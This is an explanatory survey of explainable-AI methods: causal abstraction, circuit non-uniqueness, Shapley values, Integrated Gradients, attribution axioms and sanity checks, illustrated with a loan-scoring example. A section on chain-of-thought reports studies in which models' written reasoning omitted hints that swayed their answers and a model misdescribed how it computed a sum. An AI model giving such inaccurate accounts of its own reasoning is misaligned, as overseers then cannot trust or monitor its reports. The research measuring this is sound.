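The two programs agree on every applicant's score. The values swapped in come from a person with a debt of 40 and a late mark. In program A, this person's extra penalty is 20, and swapping it in lowers the applicant's score from 0 to −10. In program B, the multiplier is 1.5 for both people, so the applicant's score stays at 0.

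In a neural network, an intermediate value is often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the numbers in a layer into new coordinates, with the value held in one or more of them. They swap those coordinates and convert the result back. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to classify whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both don't. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier work had found no set of neurons that matched these steps, but rotating the layer's coordinates revealed the steps.

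*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction is all or nothing, which makes it hard to apply to partial explanations. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theory does have approximate versions. But approximation raises the question of whether a simple algorithm with a few errors explains a network better than a complicated one that fits perfectly.

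### Several accounts can pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such standards single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every *circuit*, meaning every part of it that connects inputs to the output.

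Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly in isolation. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways. They also tested two algorithms by swapping intermediate values. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to locate them in the network. When they enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one.

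The freedom to choose an alignment map makes the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm there is a map that makes them match. It also tested language models with random weights on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The models could not do the task, but with flexible maps their match with an algorithm for it reached 100%, because the maps supplied the missing computation.

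The two loan programs show how a map can do this. In program B, debt × (multiplier − 1) equals program A's extra penalty, so a map that is allowed to multiply these values can turn B's internal state into A's. B then passes the test for A. A linear map cannot make this conversion because it can only add weighted values.

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and call even such a contrived match an implementation, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People rarely want to explain only the cases they have already observed, so a good account should predict what the model will do with new inputs or after further training. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, in which intermediate variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency. Sutter and colleagues'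 own results fit this reply, since simpler maps were enough as training progressed.

However, restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that writes "the key is" but "the keys are". Suppose one direction in its internal state separates "man" from "woman" without affecting the verb, and another controls the choice between "is" and "are". A linear map can pick a direction halfway between the two. Copying the value along that direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man also moves the state along the direction that controls the verb, so "is" becomes "are". The test then wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to select the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in real models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and conclude that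 passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account.

Other results make the lack of a unique circuit less worrying. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with either kind of word also worked on the other. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences came largely from the extraction procedure, which has to choose between interchangeable connections. When Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two different rules, the same tests detected the difference.

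Conclusions can also depend on the type of intervention. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs. A claim about a model's mechanism is therefore more convincing if it holds under several kinds of intervention.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that several valid explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Physics has a precedent in Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This defence works as long as the explanations agree about the results of anything someone might want to do with the model. Where they disagree, as programs A and B do about the swap, researchers can test that difference in the next experiment.

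### A clash with implementation invariance

A trace should distinguish between two programs that produce the same outputs by different steps. However, a popular axiom for feature attributions, *implementation invariance*, requires models that give the same output for every input to receive the same attributions. The axiom is appealing because an applicant who wants to know how much her debt counted should not get a different answer because a programmer arranged the formula differently.

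A method that follows the internal steps can break this axiom. Suppose it passes the applicant's deduction of 30 backwards and splits each product's share equally among the factors that vary. In program A, debt gets the basic charge of 20 and half of the extra 10, for a total of 25, and the late mark gets the other 5. In program B, debt gets 15, which is half of the 30. The other 15 goes to the multiplier of 1.5 and is divided between the constant 1 and the late mark.

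| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 25 | 15 |
| Late mark | 5 | 5 |
| Constant | – | 10 |

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Here the purpose of the explanation can settle that preference. The difference between the programs is irrelevant to the applicant, because both would give her the same score however her details changed. It matters to a regulator who wants to know what a reform would do. If the lender raised its basic charge from 1 to 1.5 per unit of debt, her deduction would be 40 in program A, where the extra penalty stays at 10, and 45 in program B, where the multiplier also applies to the higher charge.

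Implementation invariance is a reasonable requirement for blaming but not for traceability. A method that meets it can show how the score depends on the inputs, but not whether the lender adds a separate penalty or charges late payers a higher rate.

### Written reasoning as a trace

Language models can also describe their own steps in words, but descriptions given after the fact can be wrong. In a companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model described the schoolbook method of adding the last digits and carrying the one, although the graph contained parallel paths for the sum's approximate size and its last digit.

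Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is more plausibly a trace, because a language model takes the text it has already written as input for the next token, so a written step can influence the answer. But the text omits the computation behind each token, and the model may also rely on something it never writes down.

One way to check whether an answer depends on the model's written reasoning is to change that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after such a change, it probably did not depend on the part that changed. Researchers can also add a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain option, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me*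 reports that in one such experiment, the reasoning models QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the experiment used only hints about the user's opinion. Another study found frequent unfaithfulness in ordinary use, without planted hints.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave 498 exam questions to 12 models with publicly available weights, using six types of hint, including hidden metadata and appeals to unethically obtained information. It examined 10,506 responses in which the model chose the wrong option that the hint favoured. Each response had a long thinking text and a visible answer. These diverged in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A user who reads only the visible answer can therefore miss an influence that appears in the thinking text.

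These figures are a limited measure of traceability. Some answers that matched the hint may have been ordinary mistakes that the hint did not cause. A low rate of divergence is not necessarily good, because the two texts also agree when neither mentions the hint. Mentioning the hint identifies one cause, but a trace would also have to show the steps between that cause and the answer.

Written reasoning is still useful where other traces are too large to read. Researchers can use it to choose which steps to test, much as they can use an attribution graph before intervening on the model. If the reasoning mentions a fact from the prompt, a researcher can remove that fact and see whether the answer changes. Omissions are harder to test because the text doesn't indicate what to remove. *Lie to Me* cites work that separates faithfulness from *monitorability* because a model's reasoning can appear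 faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out a key factor.

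## Dividing an output among the input features

An applicant who wants to know how her own details affected her score needs a blaming explanation, not a trace of the lender's program. This is usually a feature attribution, which divides the 40-point gap between her score and the reference input's score among income, debt and the late mark.

Feature attribution has more exact principles than any other part of explainable AI, for three reasons. An attribution is always a list of numbers, so a requirement on it can be written as an equation. Game theorists had already studied a similar problem, how to divide a joint profit or cost among the people who produced it. And researchers can't look up the correct shares, so they defend their methods by proving that the methods satisfy reasonable axioms. For example, the late mark and the debt together lower the applicant's score by an extra 10 points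 that neither would have removed alone, and nothing in the formula determines how to divide those 10 points between them.

### The main axioms

Let f be the model, x the input, x′ the reference input and φᵢ the share of feature i. Five axioms recur:

- *Completeness*: the shares add up to the difference in output, so Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).
- *Sensitivity*: if x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then φᵢ ≠ 0.
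- *Dummy*: if the output never depends on feature i, then φᵢ = 0.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping features i and j never changes the output, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- *Linearity*: the shares for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their shares, so φᵢ(af + bg) = aφᵢ(f) + bφᵢ(g).

Many authors add implementation invariance, the axiom that conflicts with tracing. Some also use "sensitivity" for the dummy axiom.

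Completeness is weak by itself, because a method that always attributed the whole difference in output to income would satisfy it. Sarpong and Commey derive sensitivity from completeness, but the derivation also needs *missingness*, the rule that a feature gets zero attribution if it has the same value in both inputs.

Completeness, dummy and linearity determine most of the shares in the loan example. Linearity allows each term of the lender's formula to be divided separately and the shares then added. Only income affects the first term, which is 20 lower for the applicant than for the reference input, so income gets −20. Only debt affects the basic charge, which is 10 higher, so debt gets −10. The extra penalty accounts for the remaining 10 points, and methods that satisfy these axioms can differ only in how they divide those points.

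### The Shapley value

The best-known division comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on games with several players. In the version for models, the players are the features. A *value function* v(S) gives the output when the features in the set S are present and the others are absent. Here, "present" means having the applicant's value and "absent" means having the reference input's value. With N as the set of all d features, the Shapley value is

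φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i}: [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The second is the change in output when feature i joins S. So if we start from the reference input and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, a feature's share is the average change in output it causes over all possible orders.

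Income always lowers the score by 20, whenever it switches. For the other two features, the order matters:

| | Change if it switches before the other | Change if it switches after the other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −10 | −15 | −12.5 |
| Late mark | −5 | −10 | −7.5 |

The three shares of −20, −12.5 and −7.5 add up to −40.

Shapley proved that no other division satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity for every value function. The proof breaks the value function into simple games, in each of which a certain group of players earns a fixed amount only if all of its members are present. The loan example contains four such games:

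- −20 if income switches;
- −10 if debt switches;
- −5 if the late mark switches;
- a further −5 if both debt and the late mark switch.

Under the dummy axiom, features outside the group get nothing. Symmetry and completeness require an equal split within the group, because every member is equally necessary. Debt and the late mark therefore get −2.5 each from the last game, and linearity allows the results of the games to be added up. Symmetry is a stronger requirement here than in the list above, because it applies to features that have the same role in a game even when they have different roles in the formula.

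Calculating exact Shapley values for three features requires eight runs of the model, and each further feature doubles the number. Beyond about 20 features, an exact calculation is usually impractical. A popular family of methods called SHAP reduces the computation. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of feature combinations. It works much like LIME, but it weights the altered inputs so that the fitted coefficients would equal the Shapley values if it used every possible combination.

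### Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution multiplies the model's gradient, its rate of change for each feature, by the difference between the feature's value and its value in the reference input. For the applicant, the rates are the weights of her linear stand-in (1 for income, −1.5 for debt and −10 for the late mark), which gives shares of −20, −15 and −10. These add up to −45, which violates completeness because the rates are steeper at the applicant's position than along the path to it from the reference input.

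The opposite error can be much larger. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with one input, x, and the output 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives only 0.034, which makes an important feature look irrelevant.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids both errors by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the input:

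IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Along this line, the effect of a unit of debt goes steadily from −1 to −1.5, averaging −1.25. Multiplying this average by the 10 units of extra debt gives −12.5. The effect of the late mark goes from −5 to −10, averaging −7.5.

| | Income | Debt | Late mark | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −20 | −12.5 | −7.5 | −40 |
| Integrated Gradients | −20 | −12.5 | −7.5 | −40 |
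| Gradient × difference | −20 | −15 | −10 | −45 |

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients agree here because the only interaction is a simple product of two features. Suppose the extra penalty were instead debt² × late mark / 40, which also takes 10 points from the applicant. The Shapley value would give −13.75 to debt and −6.25 to the late mark, and Integrated Gradients would give −14.17 and −5.83. Both pairs add up to −20, and no experiment on the model could show which is right.

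Both methods also evaluate cases that may never occur. Integrated Gradients uses the gradient halfway along the line, for someone with half a late mark. This causes no trouble for the lender's formula, but a neural network trained only on zeros and ones could behave in any way at one half. The Shapley value avoids fractions, but it can pair one person's income with another person's debt, giving a combination that no real customer has.

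### What the uniqueness proofs leave open

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP with a uniqueness theorem of their own. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the theorem uses completeness, missingness and *consistency*. Consistency means that a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination. Only the Shapley value meets all three. But the theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function, and there are several ways to define an absent feature. One can give it the reference input's value, as above, or draw its value from the data. The *interventional* version draws the value without regard to the other features, while the *conditional* version draws it only from cases that match the features that are present.

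Suppose the lender's records also show who received a reminder letter. Half of the customers have a late mark, and all of them, but no one else, got a letter. If a formula subtracts 10 points for a late mark and ignores the letter, the average customer loses 5 points and the applicant loses 10, which leaves a difference of 5 points to explain.

| | Late mark | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −5 | 0 |
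| Conditional | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The conditional version assigns part of the output to a feature that the formula doesn't use, because knowing about the letter alone reveals the late mark. This violates the dummy axiom for the model, though not for the value function. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue for the interventional version because the conditional one confuses association with cause. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version tests the model on implausible cases. Only the interventional version gives the correct answer for an applicant who suspects that the letter itself counted against her.

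The claims for Integrated Gradients have also needed qualification. Its inventors argued that their axioms single out the straight line among all paths, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn added three more characterisations in 2025. Sarpong and Commey point out that each of these results covers only a class of attributions fixed in advance.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) report in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Lerma and Lucas found the original statement of completeness false in general. Completeness holds if the gradient exists everywhere and varies continuously. It can fail for a model such as max(x₁, x₂) when the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The model has a kink all along that line, so there is no gradient to average.

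### Dependence on the reference input

Another person has an income of 40, a debt of 20 and no late mark, which gives him a score of 20. When the applicant is compared with him, the Shapley shares become −10 for income, 0 for debt and −10 for the late mark, even though the model, the applicant and her score are the same as before.

Both answers are valid. The reference input is the foil in a contrastive question, and debt cannot explain why the applicant scored lower than someone with the same debt. But it would be wrong to read the 0 as "debt doesn't matter", because she would have got the loan with a debt of about 6.7.

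For images, a common reference input is an all-black picture. Under missingness, black pixels then get no credit, even if the classifier recognises a panther by its colour. Developers sometimes use a blurred copy of the image instead, or average the attributions over many reference inputs from the training data. Averaging over the two people in the loan example would give −15, −6.25 and −8.75, which add up to −30, the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of those two people. Averaging makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice of reference, but the result no longer compares the applicant with a particular person.

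### Five choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey's survey of attribution methods, which covers 105 works, traces many disagreements to five choices that users rarely see. The loan example shows how much each can matter:

| Choice | What it determines | Effect in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | The reminder letter gets 0 or −2.5 |
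| Reference input | What the input is compared with | Debt gets −12.5 or 0 |
| Path | The route from the reference input to the input | Debt gets −12.5 on a straight line, or −10 if it changes before the late mark |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME's weight for debt is −1.5 or −1.25 |
| Conservation rule | What a backward pass through the network preserves | For the customer with a score of 30, the shares add up to 30 or to −10 |

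The last row compares layer-wise relevance propagation with DeepLIFT, which passes back the difference from the reference input's output instead of the output itself.

Sarpong and Commey also ask researchers to state which output they are explaining. The choice of output matters as much as the other choices. If the output is the decision instead of the score, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the Shapley shares against the original reference input are −⅔ for income and −⅙ each for debt and the late mark. Income's share of the total rises from half to two thirds. Integrated Gradients cannot divide the decision, because the decision's gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it is undefined.

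The survey centres on a table showing which methods satisfy which axioms. The selection below includes four methods not yet introduced. *Guided Integrated Gradients* adapts its path to the model's gradient. The *plain gradient* is the list of rates without any multiplication. *Occlusion* replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, and records the change in output. *Guided backpropagation* discards some of the negative signals when calculating the gradient.

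| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Symmetry | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
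| Gradient × input | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plain gradient | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Occlusion | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | Depends | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No | No | No | No |

"Depends" means the axiom holds only for some architectures, settings or variants. For example, gradient × input is complete only for linear models, and LIME is complete only if it uses KernelSHAP's weights.

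Some entries look wrong. If swapping two features never changes the output, the model's rates of change for them are equal wherever their values are equal, so the plain gradient and gradient × input do satisfy symmetry. Guided Integrated Gradients should fail linearity, because the sum of two models can have a different path from either one. The Shapley value fails the dummy axiom if it uses the conditional value function, as the reminder letter shows.

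The first two rows are identical, but the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give different shares in the example with squared debt. Satisfying all six axioms therefore does not determine the shares. The survey credits consistency to the Shapley value but not to Integrated Gradients, so requiring it would rule out the latter. Anyone who adds that requirement would first have to explain why consistency should matter to an applicant.

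### When the shares cannot predict the model's behaviour

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

They consider a user who sees only the attribution and wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near a given input. For instance, the score might rise or fall as debt increases slightly. Let *specificity* be the probability that the user accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* the probability that the user accepts the second when that is true. Both are worst-case figures over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any method that is complete and linear, and any rule for interpreting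 its shares,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin also reaches 1.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The reference data must include some cases outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, and the class of possible models must include every model that behaves as the hypotheses describe inside that neighbourhood and is piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. An attribution method is "linear" in this theorem if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function.

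Two imaginary lenders show how the proof works. Each adds a term for debt to a term for income, and the debt terms are as follows, with straight lines between the points:

| Debt | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (reference input) | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 5 | −5 |
| 20 (applicant) | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | −5 | 5 |

Completeness and linearity require debt's share to be the debt term's value at 20 minus its value at 10, which is −10 for both lenders. But paying off a little debt would raise the applicant's score with lender A and lower it with lender B, and the share doesn't distinguish these cases. The general proof uses the same method for any pair of behaviours. It keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it further away until the share has the value the proof needs.

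Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP has both completeness and linearity. Their point is that having both does not make the shares informative about nearby changes. Later papers sometimes misreport this result as a conflict between axioms. For example, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads write in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

A worst-case theorem allows for models as strange as Lender B's policy, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a simple family of one-feature models with a randomly drawn coefficient, they proved that the share has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time when used to predict the effect of a small change.

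They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and calculated attributions for 20 test cases per network. The two tasks were to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

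The first task used a crude rule that treated a large positive share as advice to raise the feature. The loan applicant's income has a share of −20 because it is below the reference input's, so following the rule would mean advising her to earn less. Dividing the share by the difference in income gives the correct rate of +1. The rule's weakness may help explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse when its reference input was the average case than when it was the lowest value of every feature, which no feature can be below. The theorem covers every rule, including division, but the methods would probably do better at this task with a more careful user than they did in the experiments.

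The theorem leaves several options open. All the methods work for linear models. The plain gradient gives correct answers about sufficiently small changes, which complete and linear methods cannot guarantee. For larger changes, one can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether ten features affect a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs. This would detect more than 90% of real effects of the size they consider, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, but the applicant is asking only about debt, and a handful of runs would answer that. Her shares are still a correct account of how she differs from the reference input, but she cannot use them to decide what to do next.

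### Ranking features that carry the same information

Caraker and colleagues study a different use of attributions, ranking the features that matter most to a model overall. They give each feature a single importance score, such as the average size of its SHAP values over many cases, and consider three requirements:

- *Faithful*: the ranking follows the importance scores of the model it describes.
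- *Stable*: the ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a trained model. Its data include both debt and monthly repayments, which rise and fall together, so the model can get the same information from either. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on debt, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on repayments. A complete ranking has to rank one of these features above the other. A stable ranking has to use the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

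Caraker and colleagues also checked this proof by computer. It assumes that both kinds of model occur, which they call the *Rashomon property*. They argue that this holds whenever the features are interchangeable in the data, training involves chance, and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Each order should then occur half the time. Real features are seldom perfectly interchangeable, so this is the extreme case, but Caraker and colleagues found instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, two retrained models disagreed about the order of one pair of features 48% of the time.

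The size of the effect depends on the type of model. In gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the errors of the earlier trees, the feature that the first tree happens to use captures most of the shared information. If the two features have correlation ρ, the theory predicts that the model will use the favoured feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the other. For ρ = 0.9 this is about 5.3, but in experiments the ratio was only between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Random forests train their trees independently, so the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

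Giving up completeness makes the other two requirements easier to reconcile. Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging the importance scores, and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. With at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of rankings changed order. The averaged ranking suits a researcher who wants to know which features are useful for predicting repayment, but it is less suitable for the refused applicant, whose refusal came from one particular model. If that model relies on debt and does not use repayments, a tie between them is wrong for her case. She needs a ranking faithful to that model, even if the lender's next model will have a different one.

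### Building attributions without the usual axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object to the axioms themselves. They show that completeness, dummy and linearity together make every method a variation on gradient × difference. Around any chosen point x₀, a smooth model is the sum of a linear part and a remainder R that contains its curvature. For the linear part, completeness and dummy leave only one possible set of shares, and linearity adds the shares of the remainder:

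φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R)

Here ∇f is the gradient and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. When x₀ is the applicant's position, the first part is −20, −15 and −10. The remainder adds 0, 2.5 and 2.5, which gives the same shares as the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients.

If the inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and small changes to the model cannot change the shares too much, the size of the second part is at most L × d × M / 2, where L measures how strongly the shares react to changes in the model, d is the number of features and M is the model's greatest curvature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that all such methods may share the faults of gradient × input, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images regardless of what the model does.

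This conclusion is convincing for models that are nearly linear. For image classifiers, the limit may be too high to rule anything out, because an image can have thousands of features and a deep network can curve sharply. Many networks also consist of flat pieces joined at kinks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the kinks first, but as the smoothed network gets closer to the original, its curvature increases and the limit grows without bound.

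Their alternative keeps only linearity and adds a continuity condition, that two models with nearly the same outputs everywhere get nearly the same attributions. They begin with the simplest possible model, which outputs 1 if the input lies inside a certain box and 0 otherwise, and let the user decide how to attribute its output. Sums of such boxes can approximate any continuous model. The attributions for the boxes therefore determine those for the whole model:

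φⱼ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμⱼ,ₓ(y)

An attribution is then a weighted sum of the model's outputs, and each method is a choice of the weights μ. The Shapley value fits this scheme if it compares the input with a fixed reference input, because it combines outputs at a finite number of points. Integrated Gradients does not fit, because it uses the model's gradients, and a change to the model that barely affects any output can still change the gradients a lot.

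One natural choice of weights gives each feature the average output over all cases that share its value. Suppose the lender's customers have incomes of 30 or 50, debts of 10 or 20, and a late mark or none, with all eight combinations equally common.

| | Average score | Difference from the overall average of 21.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with her income | 11.25 | −10 |
| Customers with her debt | 15 | −6.25 |
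| Customers with a late mark | 17.5 | −3.75 |

The averages are easy to explain to the applicant, but they break two of the abandoned axioms. Completeness fails because they do not add up to her score or to any difference between scores, and the dummy axiom fails because a feature the formula does not use would get 21.25 instead of 0. Subtracting the overall average from each one restores the dummy axiom, but completeness still fails because the differences add up to −20, while her score is 21.25 below the average. The missing 1.25 points come from the combination of a high debt and a late mark, which no single-feature average can capture.

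Taimeskhanov and Garreau offer little help in choosing the weights. They show how to find weights that recover the important features of a linear model, but only when those features are already known. A lender using their scheme would still have to decide which customers to compare the applicant with.

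## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Axioms narrow the choice of attribution method, but methods that satisfy the same axioms can still give different attributions for the same output. This is one reason to also test methods by experiment, as Ronge and colleagues recommend in their principle of scientific testing.

Researchers can test an explanation on the model to check whether it is true, and on people to check whether it helps them. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argue that researchers need both kinds of test, because an accurate explanation can still fail to improve its reader's understanding.

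### Faithfulness and plausibility

A *plausible* explanation looks convincing but may not be faithful to the model. A loan applicant would find "The lender refused you because you once paid late" convincing, but it is false as it stands, because the lender would have refused her even without the late payment.

A faithful explanation can also look absurd, because a model trained on flawed data may learn connections that make no sense. Nauta and colleagues report a warning from several researchers that an odd-looking explanation may come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and that nobody can tell which by looking at it. The same holds for explanations that look right. A heatmap that highlights the bird in a picture may show what the classifier used, or only where the bird is.

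Since the true explanation of a neural network's output is usually unknown, researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They damage the model and see whether the explanation changes, remove the features the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, or build a test case for which they already know the correct explanation.

### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the minimal requirement that an explanation of a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. They made heatmaps for trained image classifiers, then replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output towards the input. After each step they made new heatmaps and compared them with the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others unchanged.

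The heatmaps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was random. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by GradCAM, a coarser heatmap based on the network's last convolutional layer. The heatmaps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM alone did change. With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative pixels disappeared almost as soon as the top layers became random.

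Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using any model. The output closely resembled some of the heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A person who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" can easily assume that the outline shows why the model chose that label.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about the images, so it does no better than chance on new ones. For handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

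These results made weight randomisation a popular test, but later work weakened the conclusions. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute the results to the choice of images. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a heatmap that highlights the digit may be correct for both the trained network and the random one. They designed tasks in which the two heatmaps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two smaller images, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted both objects for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so guided backpropagation passed the test.

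Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the procedure because randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so a faithful method has to give that pixel a zero both before and after randomisation. In the small network that reproduces the lender's formula, for example, neither hidden neuron depends on the reminder letter, so the letter's share should be zero whatever random weights the output receives. Some networks also have *skip connections*, which carry signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. If the model has changed that little, its explanation should not change much either.

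The test also rewards noise. Adebayo and colleagues measured the likeness of two heatmaps A and B partly by *structural similarity*, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor very small. A method that ignored the model and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, so the plain gradient may owe part of its success to this.

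The test can still show that a method is not describing the model, which is the case if its heatmap stays the same on pictures where the trained and random networks should clearly differ. Passing the test is much less informative, and Binder and colleagues advise against using the scores to rank methods.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored the features with a common test, in which a language model describes each feature in words and then uses the description to try to pick out the text that activates it. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained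 ones, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. When the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

One possible reason is that a random network passes on much of the structure of its input. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. So the descriptions of the random models' features may have been accurate, but a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

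### Deleting features and retraining the model

Deletion tests, such as Deletion AUC, change the input rather than the model. Their known weakness is that the altered inputs may be unlike the data the model was trained on.

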